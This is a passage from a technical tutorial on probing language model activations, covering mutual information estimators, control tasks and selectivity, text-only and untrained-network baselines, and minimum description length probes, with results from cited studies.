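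| Estimator | 16-dimensional features | 512-dimensional features | 784 raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 bits | too slow | too slow |
| MINE | 0.01 bits | 0.03 bits | 0.58 bits |
| NWJ | 0.03 bits | 0.04 bits | 1.96 bits |
| InfoNCE | 0.01 bits | 0.04 bits | too slow |
| MINDE-C | 0.17 bits | unstable | 0.74 bits |
| MINDE-J | 9.38 bits | unstable | unstable |

The critics did well on features and poorly on raw pixels, so Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators. A model's activations are more like the features than the pixels, but these features came from a network trained on images from the same collection, and a layer of a language model encodes many things besides the concept of interest. Errors on activations are therefore probably larger than the small errors in the first two columns.

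Generative estimators did best when the mutual information was very high. With 64 dimensions per variable, 100,000 samples and a true value of 185 bits, MINDE-C recovered about 144 bits from Gaussian data, far more than the critics did. Transforming each coordinate to have a uniform distribution, which does not change the mutual information, lowered the estimate to about 72 bits. With few samples, the generative estimators were the least reliable and tended to overestimate.

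Even a simple formula can be hard to evaluate accurately when the mutual information is high. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share about 9.5 bits, but an error of one in a million in the correlation, roughly the size of the errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, can change that answer a lot.

### When 256 samples are enough

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of samples an estimator needs depends on how many underlying variables link the two sides, and much less on how many coordinates the data has. They generated ten pairs of related variables that shared 4 bits, and passed each side through a fixed random neural network with 500 outputs. Their procedure with InfoNCE estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples and 3.7 ± 0.1 bits from 16,384.

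Other methods did much worse on the same task. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. The diffusion-based estimators MINDE-C and MINDE-J gave 131 and 412 bits with 16,384 samples, and failed completely with 256. The InfoNCE procedure also worked well only when there were few underlying variables. With 100 variables, it recovered only part of the 4 bits even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 variables its estimates stayed far below the true value.

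A yes/no concept is easier to handle in one respect, because all the information the activations contain about it can be summarised in a single number, the probability of "yes" given the activations. But that number may be a complicated function of thousands of coordinates, and the experiment does not show that 256 texts are enough to learn it.

To address overfitting, the researchers stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but report the estimate on the training data at that point. They argue that the held-out value is usually too low because the critic has not been fitted to that data. The training-data estimate may be more accurate, but it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, so it is unsuitable for certifying that information is present.

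The procedure also includes a test of whether the estimate is reliable. The researchers divide the data into γ equal parts, for γ from 1 to 10, and run the estimator on each part. They plot the average estimate against γ. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to γ = 0, which corresponds to unlimited data. If the points curve, they drop the largest values of γ, where the parts are smallest, and try again. If the points still curve when only γ = 1 to 5 remain, they report that the estimate is unreliable.

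However, a straight line does not guarantee a correct answer. Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the test to f-DIME, another critic method, on the same 4-bit task. With 16,384 samples, the line was nearly straight, but the estimate was 3.51 ± 0.06 bits, with the true 4 bits far outside the error bars. With 256 samples, the estimate was 1.14 ± 0.15 bits, and the line still passed the formal test for curvature, although it ran above the points for the smallest parts.

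### Checks to run on real activations

The simplest check is to compare the estimate with the concept's entropy, which mutual information can't exceed. An estimate clearly above 1 bit for a yes/no concept is wrong, regardless of the method's error bars. Song and Ermon propose further checks based on properties that mutual information must have, such as doubling when the data consists of two independent copies. On images, the critic methods failed the doubling test when mutual information was high, and the generative method failed other tests when it was low.

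A researcher can test an estimator on the model's own activations by creating labels that share a known amount of information with them. The researcher starts with two groups of texts that the activations clearly separate, such as English and French, and tosses a fair coin for each example, with heads standing for English and tails for French. The researcher then draws a text from the matching group 89% of the time and from the other group 11% of the time. The activations carry 0.50 bits about the coin toss, so the researcher can see how close the estimator comes with the real dimension and sample size. Language is easy to read from activations, so the test is worth repeating with a harder property, such as whether exactly one of two conditions holds.

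Shuffling the labels makes the true information zero. The researcher should rerun the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including the choice of layer and settings, because any of these steps can fit noise. If the real labels carried no information, their estimate would exceed all of 19 shuffled estimates at most 5% of the time. When texts come in groups with the same label, the shuffle should keep each group together. This check detects false information but not estimates that are too low, so an estimator that always returned zero would pass.

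**Growing subsamples.** The researcher runs the estimator on several random subsets of each size, such as 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 texts. An estimate that keeps rising with subset size suggests that the estimator is still missing information, while one that keeps falling suggests that overfitting inflated the estimates from smaller subsets. If the estimate levels off, sample size is probably no longer the main source of error, but the critic may still be too simple or the InfoNCE batch too small. Repeating the run with a larger critic and a larger batch can reveal either problem.

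## Telling the model's contribution from the probe's

A probe that scores well on new texts shows that their activations contain information about the labels. It doesn't show whether the model computed the concept. The model may have computed it and stored it in a form that a simple rule can read, or the probe may have computed it from simpler information in the activations, such as the identity of each word. It is also possible that neither computed the concept, and the probe instead learned something superficial that correlates with the labels in the dataset, such as length or vocabulary.

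Suppose someone trains a probe on 1,000 harmful requests from one dataset and 1,000 harmless ones from another. If the harmful requests are mostly short commands and the harmless ones are long questions, a probe that measures length will do well on held-out texts from the same two datasets. The measured information about the labels is real, because length does predict the labels in those datasets, but it would be of little use to someone monitoring other requests.

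A single score can't separate these explanations, so researchers change one thing at a time (the labels, the network, the input or the test texts), run the probe again and compare the scores.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to identify parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "cat" was assigned the adverb tag, every "cat" in the training and test data counted as an adverb. These tags follow no rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data, which limits the best possible score.

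selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results for the first layer of ELMo, the 2018 language model, were as follows.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The larger network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its far greater capacity to memorise words could easily account for its advantage on the real tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy on those tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the larger network's selectivity was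 4.1 points. Training on fewer sentences did help, probably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger network often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate features, the word's plural ending and its use in a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. If so, the larger probe was computing the tag itself instead of reading it from the model.

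### Is learning a task different from reading it?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a probe's high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy. In their framework, a probe that learns the task better reveals more of the information in the activations.

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended the distinction with the same mathematics. They argue that log loss can be low either because the mutual information is high or because the KL divergence is low, meaning that the probe has learned the task well. This is only partly right, because if the activations carry no information about the concept, the log loss is at least Ent(C) however well the probe has learned. But differences in log loss between layers do come from the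 KL term, as shown earlier. They reflect how much computation each layer leaves to the probe, which is what Hewitt and Liang were asking about.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, the gain over a control function, and showed that the two have nearly the same error terms when both use log loss. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This is false once the labels are drawn, because the activations identify the word and the word determines its label. The result still holds, because the derivation only needs the information the activations carry about the random labels to be constant, and it is constant at its maximum.

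Zhu and Rudzicz's experimental evidence is weaker. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both measures and report that the rankings "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider these correlations good because switching between accuracy and log loss within one measure gave correlations of 0.06 to 0.18. A researcher would still often choose a different probe depending on which measure they used.

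### When the model makes the random labels readable

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. The probe does the memorising, but it first has to identify the word, and the representation can make that easy or hard.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this problem in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained a series of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself would output the label, instead of training a separate classifier. They compared this prompting probe with two ordinary probes, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

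| Reader | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Small neural network | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the trained model, the prompting probe had the lowest selectivity (19.8 points, compared with 24.4 and 40.8), which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the untrained model, it did barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns the least. Its accuracy on random tags fell from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the untrained one, so that accuracy doesn't depend only on the probe.

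A prompting probe runs through the entire model, so a random network may be unable to use the added vectors. Li and colleagues suggest something similar. But the two ordinary probes also did worse on random tags when trained on the untrained network's representations, by 13 and 24 points, so their control accuracy depended on the representation too.

Differences in selectivity (accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on random ones) are hard to interpret when comparing layers. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 points against 26.0) because accuracy on the random tags fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. The rise in selectivity came entirely from words being harder to recognise in the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on that layer rely less on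 word identity. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the layer represents grammar better.

Zero selectivity has no special meaning either. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A neural network probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7 points. This could happen even if ELMo's activations encode grammar, because three simple rules may be easier to learn than English syntax.

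### What selectivity can still settle

Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations and the same task. If two probes are equally accurate on the real labels, the one with the lower control accuracy was less able to memorise, so its score is better evidence that the concept was easy to read from the activations. Researchers can use selectivity to choose a probe's size, but not to rank models or to divide a score between the model and the probe. For example, the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 points doesn't mean that ELMo supplied 26.0 points of its 97.2% accuracy.

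A control task also needs items that appear in both the training and the test data. In part-of-speech tagging, these items are words. For a probe that detects false statements about cities, they could be the cities, each with a random label.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled a vector "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks (0.5 is chance).

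Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out where a vector came from. The researchers tested this in two ways:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled among vectors at the same position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

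The first control measures how well a probe can identify positions. The second keeps only the success rate at each position, and those rates can explain very little of the score. The main exception is Qwen's probe for a task about judging causes, which scored only 0.524, slightly below the first control.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all vectors from each question on the same side of each training split. The probe could still be detecting easy questions. If easy questions have more recovering vectors, such a probe would outperform both controls. Comparing only vectors from the same question would test this.

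### Shuffled labels

Many studies use a simpler control, described earlier, in which the labels of individual texts are shuffled. For a balanced yes/no concept, the expected accuracy on new texts is then 50%, however much the probe can memorise, so a clearly higher score means the procedure has a fault.

Even a huge probe that could learn a concept from scratch would score about 50% if its training labels were shuffled, because there would be nothing left to learn. *What are They Thinking?* trained linear probes to detect concepts such as ambition and envy in seven open models. When the researchers shuffled the training labels or randomised the input tokens, accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%. They conclude that the probes are not learning the concepts themselves, but the shuffled-label result does not show this.

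Shuffling can't detect surface cues either, because it breaks both the link between cue and label and the link between concept and label. In the same paper, the researchers averaged Llama-3-8B's input embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before any layer has processed them, to get a bag of words that ignores word order. A probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 91% for a probe on the last token at layer 15. Word choice could therefore explain most of the layer 15 result.

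*What are They Thinking?* also tested smaller probes by compressing the activations to a few dimensions. At layer 15, accuracy was 74% with 20 parameters and 80% with 80 parameters, against 91% with all 4,096. A probe with 20 parameters can't memorise much, so its accuracy is better evidence of the model's contribution than the shuffled-label results are. But those few dimensions could encode a surface cue rather than the concept.

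### Untrained networks

Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights tests whether training contributed anything. The untrained network keeps all the information in the text, as explained earlier, so any difference in scores reflects how easily the probe can extract it.

The result of a random baseline depends on which weights are randomised, so a report of one is incomplete without that detail. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that combine them with context. A linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as that of a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. Li and colleagues randomised every weight in GPT-2, and their linear probe's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that the trained word vectors supply most of what a probe needs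 for this task.

Another baseline worth reporting is the accuracy from always guessing the most common label, which can be well above 50% on a yes/no question. Li and colleagues also tested whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Always giving the more common answer scored 78.33%, and so did all three probes on the untrained GPT-2. On the trained model, the probes scored between 81% and 91%.

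### Scores too close to the ceiling

An untrained network can show that training mattered without helping to rank anything. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained linear probes on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, to recognise 164 elements of Python. For the "for" loop, the positive examples contained a loop, and the negative examples contained the word "for" in another role, such as inside a comment or a string, so the word alone could not distinguish them. Wilam built the prompts from a few basic structures and tested each probe on structures it had not seen in training. With shuffled labels, the probes scored 50%.

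| Network | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.3% |
| After 4 billion tokens of training | 99.8% |
| After 2 trillion tokens of training | 99.9% |

Training clearly made these elements of Python much easier for the probes to read. But the probes' scores had almost no room to improve after the first trained checkpoint, although the model went on to train on nearly 500 times as much text. At each trained checkpoint, about 145 of the 164 probes scored at least 99%. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between 99.8% and 99.9% is a single prompt, so a ranking of layers or checkpoints by these scores would mostly reflect noise.

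Converting the scores to bits doesn't help, because a balanced yes/no concept carries at most 1 bit. A probe that is right 99.8% of the time, and gives each answer 99.8% confidence, shows that at least 0.979 bits are present. At 99.9%, the figure is 0.989 bits. Wilam also tried AUROC and a harder task, telling a "for" loop from the "for" in a list comprehension, and both reached the ceiling too. Measures of the effort a probe needs, such as description length, can still distinguish probes with accuracy near 100%.

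### Classifiers that see only the text

If a simple classifier that never sees the activations does as well as the probe, there is no need to credit the model. In theory, a perfect text classifier would always do at least as well, since the activations can't contain more information than the text. The comparison is therefore informative only when the classifier is weak, for instance because it counts words. A probe that beats it shows that the model has made something easier to read than word counts do. (Conditional V-information, covered later, turns this comparison into a quantity in bits.)

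In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to study what language models represent about a user's request before they answer. They trained three linear probes on 1,600 requests, one each to predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. On 920 test requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three answers right 94.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. But a bag-of-words classifier scored 83.3%, a version that also used short sequences of letters scored 86.0%, and a classifier using vectors from E5, a separate text-embedding model, scored 84.1%.

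The test was fairly demanding. The researchers wrote most of the requests in sets of eight, one for each combination of answers within the same scenario, so the topic didn't reveal the labels. They also included 400 requests from subject areas absent from that part of the training data, and 200 based mainly on benchmarks they hadn't used for training. Holding out whole sources can reveal that a probe has learned a dataset's style, but not that it relies on a cue that works in every source, such as the word "book" in requests that change something.

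Choo and colleagues therefore wrote 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong answer. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request.

| What the wording is misleading about | Requests | Bag of words | Best text-only classifier | Llama probe |
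|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for outside information | 77 | 61.0% | 64.9% | 72.7% |
| Need for processing | 70 | 44.3% | 55.7% | 67.1% |
| Changing something in the world | 73 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 97.3% |

The probes beat the bag of words by 11.7, 22.9 and 17.8 percentage points. Against the best text-only classifier in each row, the first two leads shrink to 7.8 and 11.4 points, while the third stays at 17.8. The 7.8-point lead is a difference of 6 requests out of 77, which could be luck. The evidence is strongest for requests that would change something, where the probe got 13 more out of 73 right than the best text-only classifier.

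The share of requests for which the probes got all three answers right also fell, from 94.0% to 60.5%. Some of this drop may be because the new requests are harder in general, but Choo and colleagues conclude that their probes remain sensitive to misleading wording. The three other models they tested gave similar results.

### Why subtracting a baseline can go wrong

Subtracting the text-only score from the probe's score may not isolate the model's contribution. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tested this subtraction on benchmark contamination, which happens when a model's training data contains questions later used to test it. A probe might be able to separate the questions a model has seen from new ones.

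Surface cues can ruin such a test. WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this purpose, contains Wikipedia texts from before and after a model's training cut-off. A classifier using surface features told the two groups apart with 85.5% accuracy, because texts from different periods cover different topics. On training and held-out texts from the Pile, a large text collection, the same kind of classifier scored 49% to 52%. Only the second comparison fairly tests whether the model remembers its training data.

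Braun then simulated activations without any contamination and measured how far the probe's best layer beat the surface classifier. This test falsely indicated contamination in 3% of runs with 96 surface features and in 99% with 1,200, so a researcher who added features as extra controls would have made it much less reliable. The larger classifier overfitted, so its accuracy on new texts fell from 65% to 57% and the probe looked better by comparison.

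Braun instead compares layers with each other, so the surface classifier's score cancels out. But surface cues are easier to read in some layers than in others. To correct for this, Braun splits the texts the model has not seen into two groups that differ on the surface, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts the result. Finally, Braun shuffles the labels many times, refitting the probe each time, to see how large a difference chance can produce.

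The hardest test of the method used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with randomly selected questions from one benchmark, repeated either 7 or 50 times. Surface features could not separate the selected questions from the rest (51% accuracy), so the comparison was fair. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this was for 7 repetitions and not for 50, where the effect should be stronger. The correction also varied more than the result it corrected. Once Braun included that variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, which is too high to support any claim of contamination.

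These results show that a baseline's score, like a probe's, depends on its settings and is subject to sampling error. A researcher who reports a probe's lead over a baseline should test the baseline at several sizes and give a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.

### Matching checks to explanations

| Other explanation for a high score | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
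| A fault in the procedure, such as choosing a layer by its test score | Repeat everything with shuffled labels | Score above chance |
| One label is much more common | Always guess the most common label | Probe barely does better |
| The probe memorised words or other recurring items | Control task with one random label per item | Control accuracy close to real accuracy |
| The probe recognises a particular word | Use the same word in both classes, in different roles | Score drops towards chance |
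| The text and the architecture are enough without training | Same probe on an untrained network | Similar score |
| Vocabulary, length or style gives away the label | Text-only classifier on the same split | Similar score |
| The probe recognises a source, topic or template | Hold out whole sources, topics or templates | Score drops on the new ones |
| A surface cue works in every source | Test texts with misleading wording | Score drops towards the text-only baseline |
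| Position in the text predicts the label | Shuffle labels among activations at the same position | Control score close to the real one |
| The baseline is badly fitted | Vary its size and settings | The probe's lead changes with them |
| The task is too easy to separate layers or models | Look at the spread of scores | Nearly all scores above 99% |

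## Pricing the effort: minimum description length probes

In Wilam's study of Python elements, most probes came so close to 100% accuracy that their scores could not rank the checkpoints. Even with the same final score, one probe may have needed 50 labelled texts and a simple rule, and another 5,000 texts and a complicated rule. To include this effort in the measure, Voita and Titov proposed counting the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has only the activations.

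### The sender and the receiver

Suppose a sender has the activations and labels of n texts, and a receiver has the same activations but no labels. The sender could ignore the activations and send each label using log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. This is the uniform code, and for a yes/no concept it takes 1 bit per label.

If both people already had the same probe q, the sender could use fewer bits by giving short codes to the labels that the probe considers likely. A label with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 99% takes 0.014 bits. The total is the probe's log loss, summed over all the labels instead of averaged.

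But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the description length includes the bits needed to convey the probe as well as the labels. Otherwise, the sender could train a huge network to memorise every label, and the rest of the message would take almost no bits. Nobody has to send a real message, since only its length matters. Voita and Titov calculate this length in two ways.

### The variational code

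The sender could transmit the probe's weights first and then the labels. Small changes to most weights hardly affect the predictions, so sending every weight to many decimal places would waste bits. The variational code uses more bits for weights that the receiver needs to know more precisely.

The sender and the receiver first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights before training. Training then produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the others. The total length is

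L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − average over θ from β of Σ log₂ q_θ(cᵢ | hᵢ)

where q_θ is the probe with weights θ. The first term is the cost of the rule and the second is the cost of the labels. Training minimises their sum, so a weight stays in use only if it saves more bits on the labels than it costs.

For example, let the prior for a weight be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the learned distribution β has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, the weight takes 5.5 bits to encode. If a standard deviation of 0.5 is precise enough, it takes 3.3 bits. A weight that the probe doesn't need can keep its prior distribution, which takes 0 bits. A probe with a million weights can therefore have a short description if it needs only a few of them to predict the labels. Voita and Titov used a prior that encourages training to remove whole neurons, so the result also roughly indicates how large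 a network the task needs.

### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both people then train the same probe on that block, using the same starting weights and the same algorithm, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels are left. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total length is

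L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σ log₂ qᵢ(c | h)

The outer sum runs over i from 1 to S − 1. The inner sum covers the labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, and qᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Here is the calculation for 1,000 labels of a balanced yes/no concept:

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Bits per label | Bits in the block | Bits above 0.3 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 70 |
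| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 30 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 20 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 0 |
| Total | | | 420 | 120 |

The labels take 420 bits instead of 1,000. Suppose a probe trained on all 1,000 labels still has a log loss of 0.3 bits per label on new texts. If that probe had been available from the start, the labels would have taken 300 bits, so the other 120 bits come from having to learn the rule.

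Voita and Titov estimate how many bits of the message describe the rule by subtracting the final probe's loss on the transmitted labels from the total message length. A large probe can memorise those labels, which brings the loss close to zero and makes nearly the whole message appear to describe the rule. It is safer to use the probe's loss on new texts.

In the example, more than half of the rule's code length comes from the first block, which takes 100 bits for any layer of any model. Comparisons therefore need the same blocks throughout, and a small first block leaves more room for differences between layers or models. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1% of the data and the total roughly doubled at each step. The order of the texts also affects the result. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova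 and colleagues, 2025) averaged the online code length over ten random orders, though it applied the method to scores for how much each word influenced a model's answer, rather than to activations.

Each probe in the online code predicts labels it has not yet seen, so the bits saved also give a lower bound on the mutual information. Here the saving is 580 bits, or 0.58 bits per label. The final probe's held-out log loss gives a tighter lower bound of 0.7 bits per label. The difference of 0.12 bits per label is the code length added by having to learn the rule, so the final probe is the better choice when the only goal is to certify that information is present.

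The online code works with any ordinary probe, while the variational code needs a special kind of network and a different loss function. However, the online code requires retraining the probe, which takes time. To reduce that time, *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a time series model, updates a single probe with a mixture of new and old samples instead of retraining it from scratch.

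### The ELMo experiments

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each word has a random tag. The model was again ELMo, from 2018. They trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on about 950,000 labels. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits), with the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
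|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took more bits to encode with both codes. Voita and Titov describe the code length for the random tags at this layer as twice that for the real tags, although the reported lengths give ratios of 1.6 and 1.7. At layers 1 and 2, the ratios ranged from 5.4 to 6.2.

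Voita and Titov conclude that at layer 0 the codelength is correct and the accuracy is not. This assumes that a good measure must always rate real grammar above random tags. Layer 0 contains each word's vector without its context, which is enough to determine the word's random tag but not always its part of speech. "Run", for example, can be a noun or a verb. A probe can therefore be more accurate on the random tags without the accuracy being wrong. The codelength shows that the probe needed a much more complicated rule to predict them.

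With the variational code, this shows in the size of the network. At layer 0, training cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 33 and 49 for the real task, but only to 214 and 137 for the control. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable probe size by trial and error, whereas here training determined the size.

Even the random tags took far fewer bits than the roughly 5,100 kilobits the uniform code would have needed, because words recur and a probe can reuse a tag once it has learned it. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* predicts that a selective probe will need at least about as many bits as the uniform code on a control task. That is reasonable if each sample has its own random label, but not if every occurrence of an item shares one.

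Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but the real tags always had the shorter code. The variational code for the real tags ranged only from 159 to 163 kilobits. Voita and Titov describe the results as stable across settings, but this is less true of the codes for the random tags, which ranged from 254 to 336 kilobits with the variational code and from 275 to 438 with the online code. The ratio between the two tasks' code lengths therefore varied with the probe settings.

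The random seed used to set the probe's starting weights could change which layer had the highest accuracy. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. The layers' codelengths, however, stayed clearly separated across five seeds.

**Random networks.** In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but gave the layers above them random weights. On a larger dataset, the online code for parts of speech took 462 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 294 from the random layers and 192 from the first trained layer. Accuracy was 95.7% for the random layers and 97.8% for the trained layer, a difference of only 2.1 percentage points. Much of the saving in code length still came without training, since mixing in context at random saved 168 kilobits compared with the word vectors and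 training the layers saved another 102.

The two codes sometimes ranked layers differently. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, ELMo's second trained layer needed 56.8 kilobits with the variational code, slightly more than the random layer's 54.3. With the online code, the trained layer needed 55 kilobits and the random layer 65. A small difference in codelength is therefore weak evidence, and it helps to compute codelengths with both codes.

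A short code doesn't show that the probe detects the concept itself, because a simple rule based on a surface cue can compress the labels just as well. A useful check is to compute the codelength for a text-only classifier on the same blocks.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, criticised description length soon after Voita and Titov proposed it. Their argument uses the loss-data curve, which plots the expected log loss L(n) of a probe on new texts against the number n of labels used to train it. Most measures of a representation correspond to some feature of this curve:

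- A probe's held-out loss is the height of the curve at one value of n.
- With a probe powerful enough to learn the true probabilities, the height that the curve approaches as n grows is the remaining uncertainty Ent(C | H), which gives the mutual information.
- The online codelength is approximately the area under the curve from zero to n.

If the curves for two layers cross, which layer has the shorter code can depend on how many labels the researcher has. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with parity. Each input is a string of random bits, and the label indicates whether an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1. One representation gives the label with some chance of error, and the other gives the original bits.

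Suppose the string has 100 bits and the error rate is 10%. A probe on the first representation can reach 90% accuracy almost immediately but can never improve, and each label takes 0.469 bits to encode. The second representation is useless at first, but after slightly more than 100 labels, a learner that solves the resulting linear equations has identified all the secret positions and makes no more mistakes. The whole message then takes 100 bits, one for each position to record whether it is in the secret set.

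| Number of labels | Code from the noisy label | Code from the original bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 bits | about 100 bits |
| 213 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 469 bits | 100 bits |

The ranking also depends on the learning method. A neural network trained in the usual way would almost certainly fail to find the secret positions, so the noisy label would keep its lead at every dataset size.

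The ranking also reversed with real data when Whitney and colleagues repeated the ELMo part-of-speech experiment with different numbers of labels. The code from layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code from layer 1 with 461 labels, but 76% longer with 474,838.

Some rankings depend much less on the size of the dataset. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) used linear probes to measure how easily geometric information could be read from models of molecules and materials. The ranking from 50 examples had a correlation of 0.964 with the ranking from the full dataset, and from 500 examples onwards the two were identical. The model PaiNN scored higher with 50 examples than SchNet did with 2,000. When differences are that large, a small dataset is enough to find them. A researcher can check whether a ranking depends on dataset size by plotting the loss-data curves and seeing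 whether they cross.

Another problem is that the codelength keeps growing as labels are added if the activations leave some uncertainty about the labels, for instance because the labellers made mistakes. In the 1,000-label example, each further label adds 0.3 bits. After a million labels, the message would be about 300,120 bits long, and only 120 of those bits would come from learning the rule.

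Normalizing by the uniform codelength does not remove the effect of dataset size. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports a compression score, the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength, to make datasets of different sizes comparable. In the example, that score is 2.4 with 1,000 labels and 3.2 with 10,000, although the activations, concept and probe are the same, because the bits needed to learn the rule make up a smaller share of a longer message. Readers also need to check which codelength is the numerator. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so lower values mean better compression.

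Description length ranks representations even when no probe has come close to learning the task. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 labels, the shortest code came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers, but none of the three allowed good predictions yet. With about 32,000 labels, the shortest code came from a network trained on photographs and was less than half as long as either of the others.

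### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues' solution is to decide first what counts as success. The researcher sets a target loss ε and measures what it takes to reach it. Surplus description length (SDL) adds up only the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σ max( 0, L(i) − ε ), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that reaches the target:

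εSC = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Once the curve falls below ε, more data adds nothing to either figure, provided the loss doesn't rise again. The 1,000-label example gives these results for three different targets:

| Target loss | Surplus description length | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 bits | 80 bits | 200 labels |
| 0.3 bits | 120 bits | 400 labels |
| 0.2 bits | at least 220 bits | more than 1,000 labels |

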